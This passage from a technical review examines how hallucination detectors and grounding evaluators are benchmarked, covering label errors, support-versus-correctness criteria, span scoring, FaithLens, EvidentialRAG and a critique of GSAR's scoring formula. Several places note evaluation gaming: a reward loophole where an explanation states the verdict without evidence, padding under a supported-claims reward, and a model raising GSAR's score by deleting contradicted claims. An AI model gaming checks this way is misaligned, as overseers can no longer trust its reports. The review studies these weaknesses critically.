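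The table shows four evaluators' macro F1 scores before and after Seo and colleagues cleaned the data. Macro F1 gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded claims.

| Evaluator | Original data | Labels corrected, ambiguous claims removed | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
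| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine evaluators. Its lead over o1 had depended on labels that were wrong or open to dispute.

How Seo and colleagues selected claims for review probably exaggerates this change. Annotators reviewed a claim only if its label differed from the answer of one of four strong language models, so every correction moved a label toward a model's answer. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 may reason similarly. The selection also helps explain o1's score of 9.4 on the ambiguous claims, because their original labels differed from the answers of similar models.

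Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous labels to the full original benchmarks. Before calculating it, they had removed about 42% of the claims as too unclear to verify.

Two other studies found similar problems. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE. Two experts relabeled every example where a group of language models disagreed with the original label. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The experts saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict, so a persuasive explanation could not have swayed them.

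Atasoy and colleagues gave their two reviewers the original labels and the models' explanations. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with a SummEval label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases. That figure is less convincing than the results of Nahum and colleagues, because fluent explanations may have influenced the reviewers. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the models' verdicts also counted as votes.

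These studies disagree on whether the labels are too strict or too lenient. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only summaries labeled "faithful", so they could find only labels that were too lenient. Atasoy and colleagues' corrections slightly increased the share of summaries labeled as hallucinated. But most of Seo and colleagues' corrections changed labels from ungrounded to grounded. Among the summaries of CNN news articles, the number of grounded examples rose from 47 to 62. If some labels are too strict and others too lenient, changing an evaluator's threshold cannot compensate for the errors.

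All these reviews also started from cases where models and labels disagreed, so they would miss any error that both made. A likely example is failing to flag statements that are true but not in the source, which judges often overlook.

### Labels that measure correctness or support

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In many tests of hallucination detectors, a model answers general-knowledge questions and a program labels each answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that this label could follow either of two criteria. If R is the reference and c is a claim in the answer, the two labels are roughly

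y_faith = 1 if, for any c, R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if, for any c, R ⊨ not c, or c is a specific claim that is false

⊨ means "implies", and a label of 1 means the answer contains a hallucination. The first criterion rejects anything the reference does not support, while the second rejects only contradictions and false details.

For example, the reference answer to a question about the color of a clear sky is "Blue", and a model answers that the sky is a shade of blue called cerulean. The reference does not mention cerulean, so y_faith is 1, but the detail is true, so y_fact is 0. If a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, "founded in 1887", both labels are 1 because the date is false.

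To measure how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to 300 questions, with three different small models answering each question. One person labeled all the answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where necessary. A second person labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

Seven language models then judged the answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference contradicts or does not support. Another explained that a detail missing from the reference is not a hallucination unless it is false. The table shows how many mistakes four of the judges made, measured against the human labels for correctness.

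| Judge | Support prompt: false alarms | Support prompt: missed | Correctness prompt: false alarms | Correctness prompt: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted, probably because the prompt told it to reject unsupported details. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt but seems to have accepted unsupported details when they were true. Two capable judges given the same prompt could therefore produce very different labels for a benchmark.

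The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, Valjakka and colleagues varied the criterion and the structure independently. Changing the criterion made a detectable difference, but adding structure did not.

They also removed the extra details from some answers and judged those answers again with the support prompt. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that the judge flagged, fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True elaborations had therefore caused many of the false alarms, but not all.

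This experiment concerns open question answering, where the reference may be a single word and a good answer often says more. Valjakka and colleagues do not extend their criticism to summaries or answers based on retrieved documents, for which support from the source is usually the right criterion. In those tasks, annotators can make the opposite mistake of judging correctness instead of support. They would then accept the remark that stroke is a leading cause of disability, and an evaluator that rightly called it unsupported would be marked wrong.

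Annotators can agree and still make this kind of mistake, because people can consistently apply the wrong criterion. Their agreement does indicate how clear the task was. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared models' answers with verified answers and evidence, and their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.94 for each of 17 models. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.46 for a benchmark of answers based on retrieved text. The benchmark's builders had selected answers that shared few words with a human-written answer, so the cases were harder than usual. Still, people may find it easier to recognise a wrong answer than to decide whether a passage supports a claim.

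### Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared

Belikova and Rykov describe an evaluator's score as a property of the evaluator and the benchmark together. In simplified form, the score of evaluator *d* on benchmark *B* is

S(d; B) = average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B

Here ℓ is the human label, ℓ̂ is the evaluator's output after conversion to the benchmark's format, and μ is the scoring rule. The result can change with the examples, labels, conversion or scoring rule, even when the evaluator stays the same, so an evaluator that scores 80% on one benchmark is not necessarily better than one that scores 75% on another.

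Even datasets within one benchmark can use different rules. Zhang and colleagues document that AggreFact-CNN counts summaries from the SummEval dataset as grounded only if every expert gave them the top rating, but counts summaries from the FRANK dataset as grounded if most annotators found no factual error. A summary that one of three annotators objected to would be ungrounded under the first rule and grounded under the second.

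The origin of the test examples also matters. RAGTruth contains errors that models made while doing ordinary tasks. PsiloQA's builders withheld the text a model needed to answer a question, which made errors more likely. HaluEval's builders asked ChatGPT to write hallucinated summaries. Belikova and Rykov caution that artificial errors may carry traces of how they were made. An evaluator could learn to recognise those traces and then do worse on the errors that users encounter.

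The problem is especially clear when an evaluator has to mark which words in a response are wrong. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations and the matching metric use characters, words, named entities or whole sentences.

In the drug example, suppose the trial report is the only source and an evaluator marks the word "prevents" in "Drug X prevents strokes". One annotator marks the same word, while another marks the whole sentence. The word has 8 characters and the sentence has 23, not counting the full stop.

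| Scoring rule | Annotator marked "prevents" | Annotator marked the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Character overlap (shared characters divided by all marked characters) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Character F1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Whole sentence right or wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both annotators identified the same problem, and neither choice is clearly wrong. Such differences are common in Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps several annotators' marks for each response. Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had marked different text in the dataset's English examples. In 22.3% of these pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's.

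They then scored each annotator as if that person were an evaluator, comparing the person's marks with those of the majority of the other annotators. The average was only 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for character F1, so an evaluator with an exact-match score of 0.29 would be doing about as well as a typical annotator.

Belikova and Rykov propose another measure, Span Coverage F1, for cases where a narrower mark should count as correct. It combines the share of the evaluator's marks that lie completely inside a human mark with the share of human marks that contain at least one of the evaluator's. In the drug example, the evaluator scores 1.00 against either annotator. If the evaluator had marked the whole sentence and the annotator only "prevents", the score would be 0.

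The new measure is easy to game. Belikova and Rykov got a perfect score by marking a single character inside each human mark, even though this covered only 3.1% of the text humans had marked. They therefore recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap, which was 0.03 in the same test.

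## Can an evaluator keep more of the evidence and still guide a decision?

An evaluator that marks specific words as unsupported shows an editor where to start, which a single label for the whole response does not. For *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a classifier of this kind, called a span detector. It takes the source, question and response together and gives each token of the response a probability of being hallucinated. A program then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. The larger of the two versions has only 396 million parameters, and the detector can check 30 to 60 responses a second on one GPU.

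The training data came from RAGTruth, in which people marked the errors in about 18,000 responses. In one example, the source describes the third quartile as dividing the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The response has "the highest 75%", and the annotators marked the words that were wrong.

The detector's F1 score was 79.2% when it only had to decide whether a response contained a hallucination. When Kovács and Recski compared the characters it marked with those the annotators had marked, F1 fell to 58.9% overall and 44.6% for summaries. Some of this gap probably reflects disagreement about where an error begins and ends, which Belikova and Rykov also found among human annotators.

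RAGTruth's annotators had also recorded whether each error conflicted with the source or merely lacked support. Kovács and Recski trained the detector on two labels that did not distinguish these types of error. It could mark the claims about disability and bleeding in the drug example, but it would mark both the same way. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extended the method to Danish and Icelandic and kept the same two labels.

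### Explaining the verdict

A written explanation can include evidence that a mark leaves out, such as the line of the trial report that contradicts a claim. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give an explanation with each yes/no verdict.

Training a model to explain its verdicts well is difficult because no simple program can grade an explanation. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens's explanations indirectly. They gave the document, the claim and the explanation to a less capable model, and rewarded the explanation if that model reached the correct verdict. They also rewarded FaithLens for reaching the correct verdict itself.

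On 12 datasets, FaithLens had an average macro F1 of 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-5.2 and 80.7% for MiniCheck. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The tests used versions of the datasets that Seo and colleagues had cleaned, so they included few of the ambiguous claims that occur in practice.

There is less evidence about FaithLens's explanations. GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 90.4 out of 100 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, slightly below the 94.4 it gave GPT-5.2's explanations. In a comparison on 120 samples, people found them more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. However, GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could do more harm than a label alone, because it gives the reader a reason to believe the mistake.

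The training reward also has a loophole, because an explanation could help the less capable model by stating the verdict without identifying the evidence. The reward still seems to have helped, since removing it lowered the explanation score from 90.4 to 84.7.

Si and colleagues kept the yes/no label because existing datasets do not share a finer set of categories. A person can read in the explanation that the trial report contradicts the claim about bleeding, but a program choosing the next action would still receive only the label "hallucinated".

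### Separating conflict from ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is none. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) illustrates this with a light bulb whose "on" and "off" states each have a probability of 0.5. A reader cannot tell from these numbers whether the two states are equally likely or whether nobody has checked the bulb.

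Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, avoid this problem. They divide a total of 1 among the possible answers, but can assign part of it to "on or off" without choosing between the two, and that part measures ignorance.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, applied the idea to retrieved passages. A small language model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer, *j*, an evidence score, eⱼ, of zero or more. With M candidate answers, the belief in each answer and the ignorance are

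bⱼ = eⱼ / (Σe + M)

u = M / (Σe + M)

An irrelevant passage has evidence scores of zero, so its ignorance is 1.

Suppose a user asks whether drug X causes bleeding, so the candidate answers are yes and no. A trial that clearly answers "yes" might have an evidence score of 8, which gives a belief of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2. If an equally strong trial answers "no", the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Their joint ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The program then calculates

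uncertainty = joint ignorance + λ × conflict

with λ set to 0.6. If uncertainty is below 0.35, the model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it declines to answer. The table applies these rules to four invented cases.

| Evidence about bleeding | Conflict | Uncertainty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong trials agree | 0 | 0.04 | Answer |
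| Two strong trials disagree | 0.64 | 0.42 | Explain the disagreement |
| One weak source (evidence score of 3) | 0 | 0.40 | Explain the disagreement |
| No source assesses bleeding | 0 | 1.00 | Decline |

The method separates conflict from ignorance but adds them together before choosing an action. With one weak source, the program would therefore instruct the model to explain a disagreement that does not exist. Hossain and colleagues keep the average conflict between passages as a diagnostic, which a developer could use to tell conflict from ignorance.

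Hossain and colleagues tested the method on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, for which the retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. Hallucinations appeared in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks retrieval quality. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers raised its estimate for their method from 33.1% to 34.8% after people checked a sample of 200 responses from all the systems and datasets.

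EvidentialRAG also declined to answer more often (39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%), and a system that answers less has fewer chances to hallucinate. But refusals do not seem to explain the whole improvement. With higher thresholds, EvidentialRAG declined only 28.4% of questions, and its hallucination rate was 32.1%.

The method treats all passages as equally reliable, so a press release would count as much as a trial with the same evidence score. Hossain and colleagues leave source credibility to future work.

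Belief functions can also describe a conflict between a model's memory and its sources. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) estimates the evidence from each separately and trains a model to answer or say "I don't know" depending on the conflict.

Researchers who separate kinds of uncertainty may still merge them to compare systems. In *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, Shi, Yue and colleagues asked models that interpret images several versions of the same question. They measured harmless variation in the answers separately from contradictions, then averaged the two measures because they needed a single score for benchmarking.

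### Claim classes and evidence weights in GSAR

In April 2026, Kamelhar of Oracle proposed GSAR (Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning), which combines detailed labels with a rule for choosing the next action. It is meant for systems in which several AI agents use different tools to investigate a technical failure and a model combines their findings into a report.

Oracle's documentation for Kamelhar's method gives the example of a report that attributes an outage to a configuration change, when the evidence shows only that the change happened thirty seconds earlier. This is the same kind of mistake as turning "associated with" into "prevents" in a summary.

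A language model judge splits the report into claims and labels each one grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) or complementary (K). A complementary claim offers a valid alternative perspective that neither repeats nor conflicts with the other claims. For instance, a report might attribute slow responses to an overloaded processor and add that a regional network problem is also plausible.

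The judge also records what type of evidence each claim relies on. Each type has a weight, which a developer can change:

| Type of evidence | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Direct match with a tool's output | 1.00 |
| Specific value from an agent's structured results | 0.95 |
| The alert that started the investigation | 0.90 |
| Complementary finding | 0.85 |
| Combination of several agents' findings | 0.80 |
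| Absence of an expected signal | 0.70 |
| The model's own inference | 0.60 |
| General knowledge of the field | 0.60 |

If W(G) is the total weight of the grounded claims, and likewise for the other classes, the score is

S = [W(G) + W(K)] / [W(G) + W(U) + ρW(X) + W(K)]

ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls the penalty for contradictions, with a default of 0.5. The score then determines the action:

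| Score | Action | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Proceed: release the report unchanged | None |
| 0.65 up to 0.80 | Regenerate: rewrite the report from the same evidence | One call to a language model |
| Below 0.65 | Replan: send agents to gather more evidence | Typically 10 to 100 times the cost of a rewrite |

The middle option is the main improvement over loops that can only redo the work or stop. By default, the system can replan twice before it returns the report with a warning that the check did not succeed. The judge can also withhold a score, which the system treats as a decision to replan.

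Kamelhar works through a report with two grounded claims (weights 1.00 and 0.95), one complementary claim (0.85), one ungrounded inference (0.60) and one contradicted inference (0.60). The report scores 2.80 / 3.70, or 0.76, so the system would rewrite it.

With equal weights, the same report would score only 0.67. It scores higher with the default weights because both failed claims are inferences, which count for less. Weighting by evidence type therefore reduces the penalty for conclusions a model drew without support from a tool, which are the errors it is most likely to make.

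### The drug example under GSAR

The default weights do not cover trial reports and advertising, so the drug example needs its own weights. Suppose claims 1, 3 and 5, which concern the trial's results, have a weight of 1, and claims 2 and 4 have a weight of 0.5. Claim 2 (drug X prevents strokes) has the lower weight because it relies on advertising, and claim 4 (stroke is a leading cause of disability) has it because it is general knowledge.

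If the judge accepts the press release as support, claims 1, 2 and 3 are grounded, with a total weight of 2.5. Claim 4 is ungrounded, and claim 5, about bleeding, is contradicted. The score is then 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5 + ρ):

| ρ | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83 | Proceed |
| 0.5 | 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71 | Regenerate |
| 1 | 2.5 / 4.0 = 0.625 | Replan |

The default gives a sensible result here. The trial report contains the information needed to correct claim 5, so a rewrite should be enough. But the action depends entirely on ρ, which the developer has to choose.

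The formula also penalises a contradiction less than a lack of support when ρ is below 1. If the judge labeled claim 5 ungrounded instead of contradicted, the score at ρ = 0.5 would fall from 0.71 to 2.5 / 4.0, or 0.625, and the system would replan. Kamelhar notes in an appendix that the two labels count the same when ρ is 1. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim can never lower the score more than an ungrounded one does. That limit is not needed to keep scores between 0 and 1. With ρ = 2, for example, this response would score 0.5.

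One argument for the lighter penalty is that a source that contradicts a claim often supplies the correction, while an unsupported claim may require a new search. That would justify choosing a rewrite over a new investigation, but the same score is also used to decide whether to release the report unchanged. Suppose a shorter response contains only claims 1, 3 and 5. Two are grounded, and the other falsely states that the trial showed no bleeding risk. The score is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80, which is just enough to proceed.

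The score has a different problem when every claim is grounded. If the response consisted only of "Drug X prevents strokes", it would score 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. The weight is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out however weak the evidence is. Kamelhar states that replacing a tool-verified claim with an inference always lowers the score, but the proof holds only if the report also contains an ungrounded or contradicted claim. Dividing the weight of the grounded claims by the number of claims would avoid this, and the advertising slogan would then score 0.5.

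The complementary class can also change the decision. The remark about disability is true, adds new information and conflicts with nothing, so a judge might reasonably call it complementary. The score would then rise to 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.86, and the system would release the response with its false claim about bleeding.

Contradicted claims stay in the denominator, so the evaluator cannot raise the score by ignoring them. A model can still raise it by deleting those claims from the report. For example, without claim 5, the drug response scores 0.83 and proceeds.

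### Tests on FEVER

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a collection of short claims that people labeled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from the available information. The claims are unrelated to technical failures. Most consist of a single fact, so the evidence weights have little effect.

For a harder test, a model therefore wrote a summary of three to five sentences about each of 200 claims. Its instructions were to include something the evidence supported, a plausible inference it did not directly support, and a confident overstatement. GSAR then evaluated these "adversarial" summaries with four different judges:

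| Judge | Proceed | Regenerate | Replan | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 |

If the model followed its instructions, every summary contained a deliberate overstatement, so a strict reviewer would have released none of them unchanged. GSAR released about two thirds with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The runs used the same prompts but may not have used identical summaries, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole difference between runs.

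Kamelhar also changed one part of the method at a time and emphasises that each change moved results in the same direction for every judge. For three of the four changes, that direction follows from the formula. Counting complementary claims as ungrounded can only lower the score, and removing the penalty for contradictions can only raise it. Without the option to rewrite, every report due for a rewrite goes to a new investigation instead, so GPT-5.4's 52 rewrites became 52 additional investigations. These counts show how often GSAR would choose a rewrite, which takes less work than a new investigation, but Kamelhar does not report whether rewriting would have fixed the reports.

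Replacing the evidence weights with equal weights lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.08. Kamelhar treats this drop as support for the original weights, but the summaries contained deliberate errors, so the lower scores may have been more accurate.

On summaries without deliberate errors, average scores were about 0.96 to 0.99 with all four judges, and none of the changes made a noticeable difference. Kamelhar reports this as a negative result and concludes that GSAR correctly does nothing when the output is sound. The result also fits the formula, in which weights have almost no effect when nearly every claim is grounded.

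### Why more "proceed" decisions do not mean more accuracy

The strongest result in favor of the complementary class came from a test on 200 single claims, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. GSAR proceeded on 100 of them, but on only 18 when Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded. A simple yes/no rule proceeded on 35.

Kamelhar calls the share of "proceed" decisions the "grounded-output rate" and describes the higher rate as an improvement. But an evaluator that approved all 200 would have the highest possible rate. The rate is informative only after someone has checked how many of the approved claims were grounded.

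FEVER's labels suggest that many of the additional approvals were wrong. Human annotators had found some claims impossible to decide, and Opus 4.7 labeled 44% of these as complementary. A complementary claim evaluated by itself scores 1, so GSAR would release it. At least some of the additional approvals were therefore claims without enough evidence, which a grounding evaluator should have stopped.

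The effect also nearly disappeared in a larger run. With 1,000 single claims and the same judge, removing the complementary class reduced "proceed" decisions by only about 21, or 2% of the claims, compared with 41% in the smaller run. Opus 4.7 also labeled 37% of the refuted claims as contradicted, up from 6%. Kamelhar does not explain the change, and later puts the effect of the class at no more than 2.1 percentage points in both runs, which is inconsistent with the smaller run's loss of 82 "proceed" decisions in 200 claims.

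In the larger study, four runs silently switched from a language model judge to a simple set of rules after access to the model failed. An audit of the saved records found the problem, and Kamelhar warns that the results would otherwise have looked like real agreement between judges. The paper does not link this failure to the smaller run.

The complementary class mattered more on 1,000 adversarial summaries, where removing it reduced the number of "proceed" decisions by about 260 with GPT-5.4, 68 with Opus 4.7 and 31 with Sonnet. These summaries contained intentional errors, so approving more of them is not clearly a benefit.

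### Missed contradictions

FEVER's labels allow a direct check of how many refuted claims each evaluator caught. In the sample of 200, Vectara's HHEM caught all of them and RAGAS caught 63%. GSAR caught 24% with GPT-5.4, the judge RAGAS also used, and 6% with Opus 4.7.

Kamelhar replies that the figures are not comparable, and this is partly right. HHEM was trained on FEVER. HHEM and RAGAS also get credit for any refuted claim that scores below 0.5, while GSAR gets credit only if the judge labels the claim contradicted. If GSAR labels a refuted claim ungrounded, the test counts it as a miss, even though the claim would score 0 and the system would not release it. Kamelhar also argues that FEVER favors a yes/no classifier because it has only two classes, but elsewhere correctly describes it as having three.

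A fairer comparison would count every refuted claim that GSAR refused to release, but Kamelhar does not report that number. The 24% is still a poor result, because GSAR has four classes partly to distinguish contradictions from missing support, and the judge failed to do so for about three quarters of the refuted claims.

The design of the test may have contributed. The search database stored the FEVER claims alongside the evidence sentences. Unless the program filtered out the claims, a search could have returned a claim as evidence for itself.

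### Agreement with a language model grader

No human graded GSAR's results. Kamelhar instead had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 50 single-claim results and 50 adversarial summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 was the GSAR judge for both samples.

For single claims, GSAR's scores had a rank correlation of +0.53 with the grader's. The grader agreed with every GSAR decision about whether to proceed, but its input included GSAR's classification of the claim, which probably made agreement more likely. With a second grading prompt, written from the viewpoint of a diagnostic engineer, the correlation fell to +0.25 and agreement on decisions fell to 68%.

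For the adversarial summaries, the correlation between GSAR scores and grades was about −0.25 with both prompts, so summaries with higher scores tended to get lower grades. This is weak evidence of a negative relationship, because the confidence intervals reach zero and nearly all the grades were low. Still, the result gives no reason to trust GSAR's scores on flawed reports, which GSAR is meant to catch. The grader and GSAR agreed on only about half the decisions to proceed, no better than chance.

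Kamelhar traces part of the disagreement to statements such as "the passages do not mention X". GPT-5.4 often classed these as grounded, with a weight of 0.70, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. This resembles the padding that Chen and colleagues saw when they rewarded a model for its share of supported claims.

A developer could lower that weight or use a stricter judge, as Kamelhar suggests. Neither change would penalize a contradiction more heavily than missing support, or stop the weights from cancelling when every claim is grounded.

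### Choosing actions from the claims

Besides the score, GSAR's judge returns a list of the claims in each class, with their evidence types, references to the evidence and a short explanation. Kamelhar advises developers to save all of this, so they can later change the weights and thresholds without repeating the investigation.

These records could also determine the action directly. One rule might block any report with a contradicted claim, no matter how many of its other claims are grounded. Another might require the report to name the source of any claim that relies only on advertising. In the drug example, the system would then use the trial report to correct the claim about bleeding, and attribute the claim about preventing strokes to the drug's maker. It would not need to search for new evidence on either point.

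Such rules would still depend on the judge to classify claims correctly. If the judge labeled a contradicted claim as complementary, a rule against contradictions would not apply to it. FaithLens classifies claims more reliably, at least on the datasets in its own tests, but its two labels could not trigger these different actions.

Oracle's documentation for Kamelhar's method, GSAR, recommends a simple yes/no check for most tasks, describing it as cheaper and "good enough most of the time". It reserves GSAR for cases such as regulated diagnostics, where releasing a wrong report would be worse than paying for another call to a judge. It also recommends tuning GSAR's thresholds on 100 to 200 human-graded reports. A developer could use the same reports to test whether GSAR makes better release decisions than the simple check.
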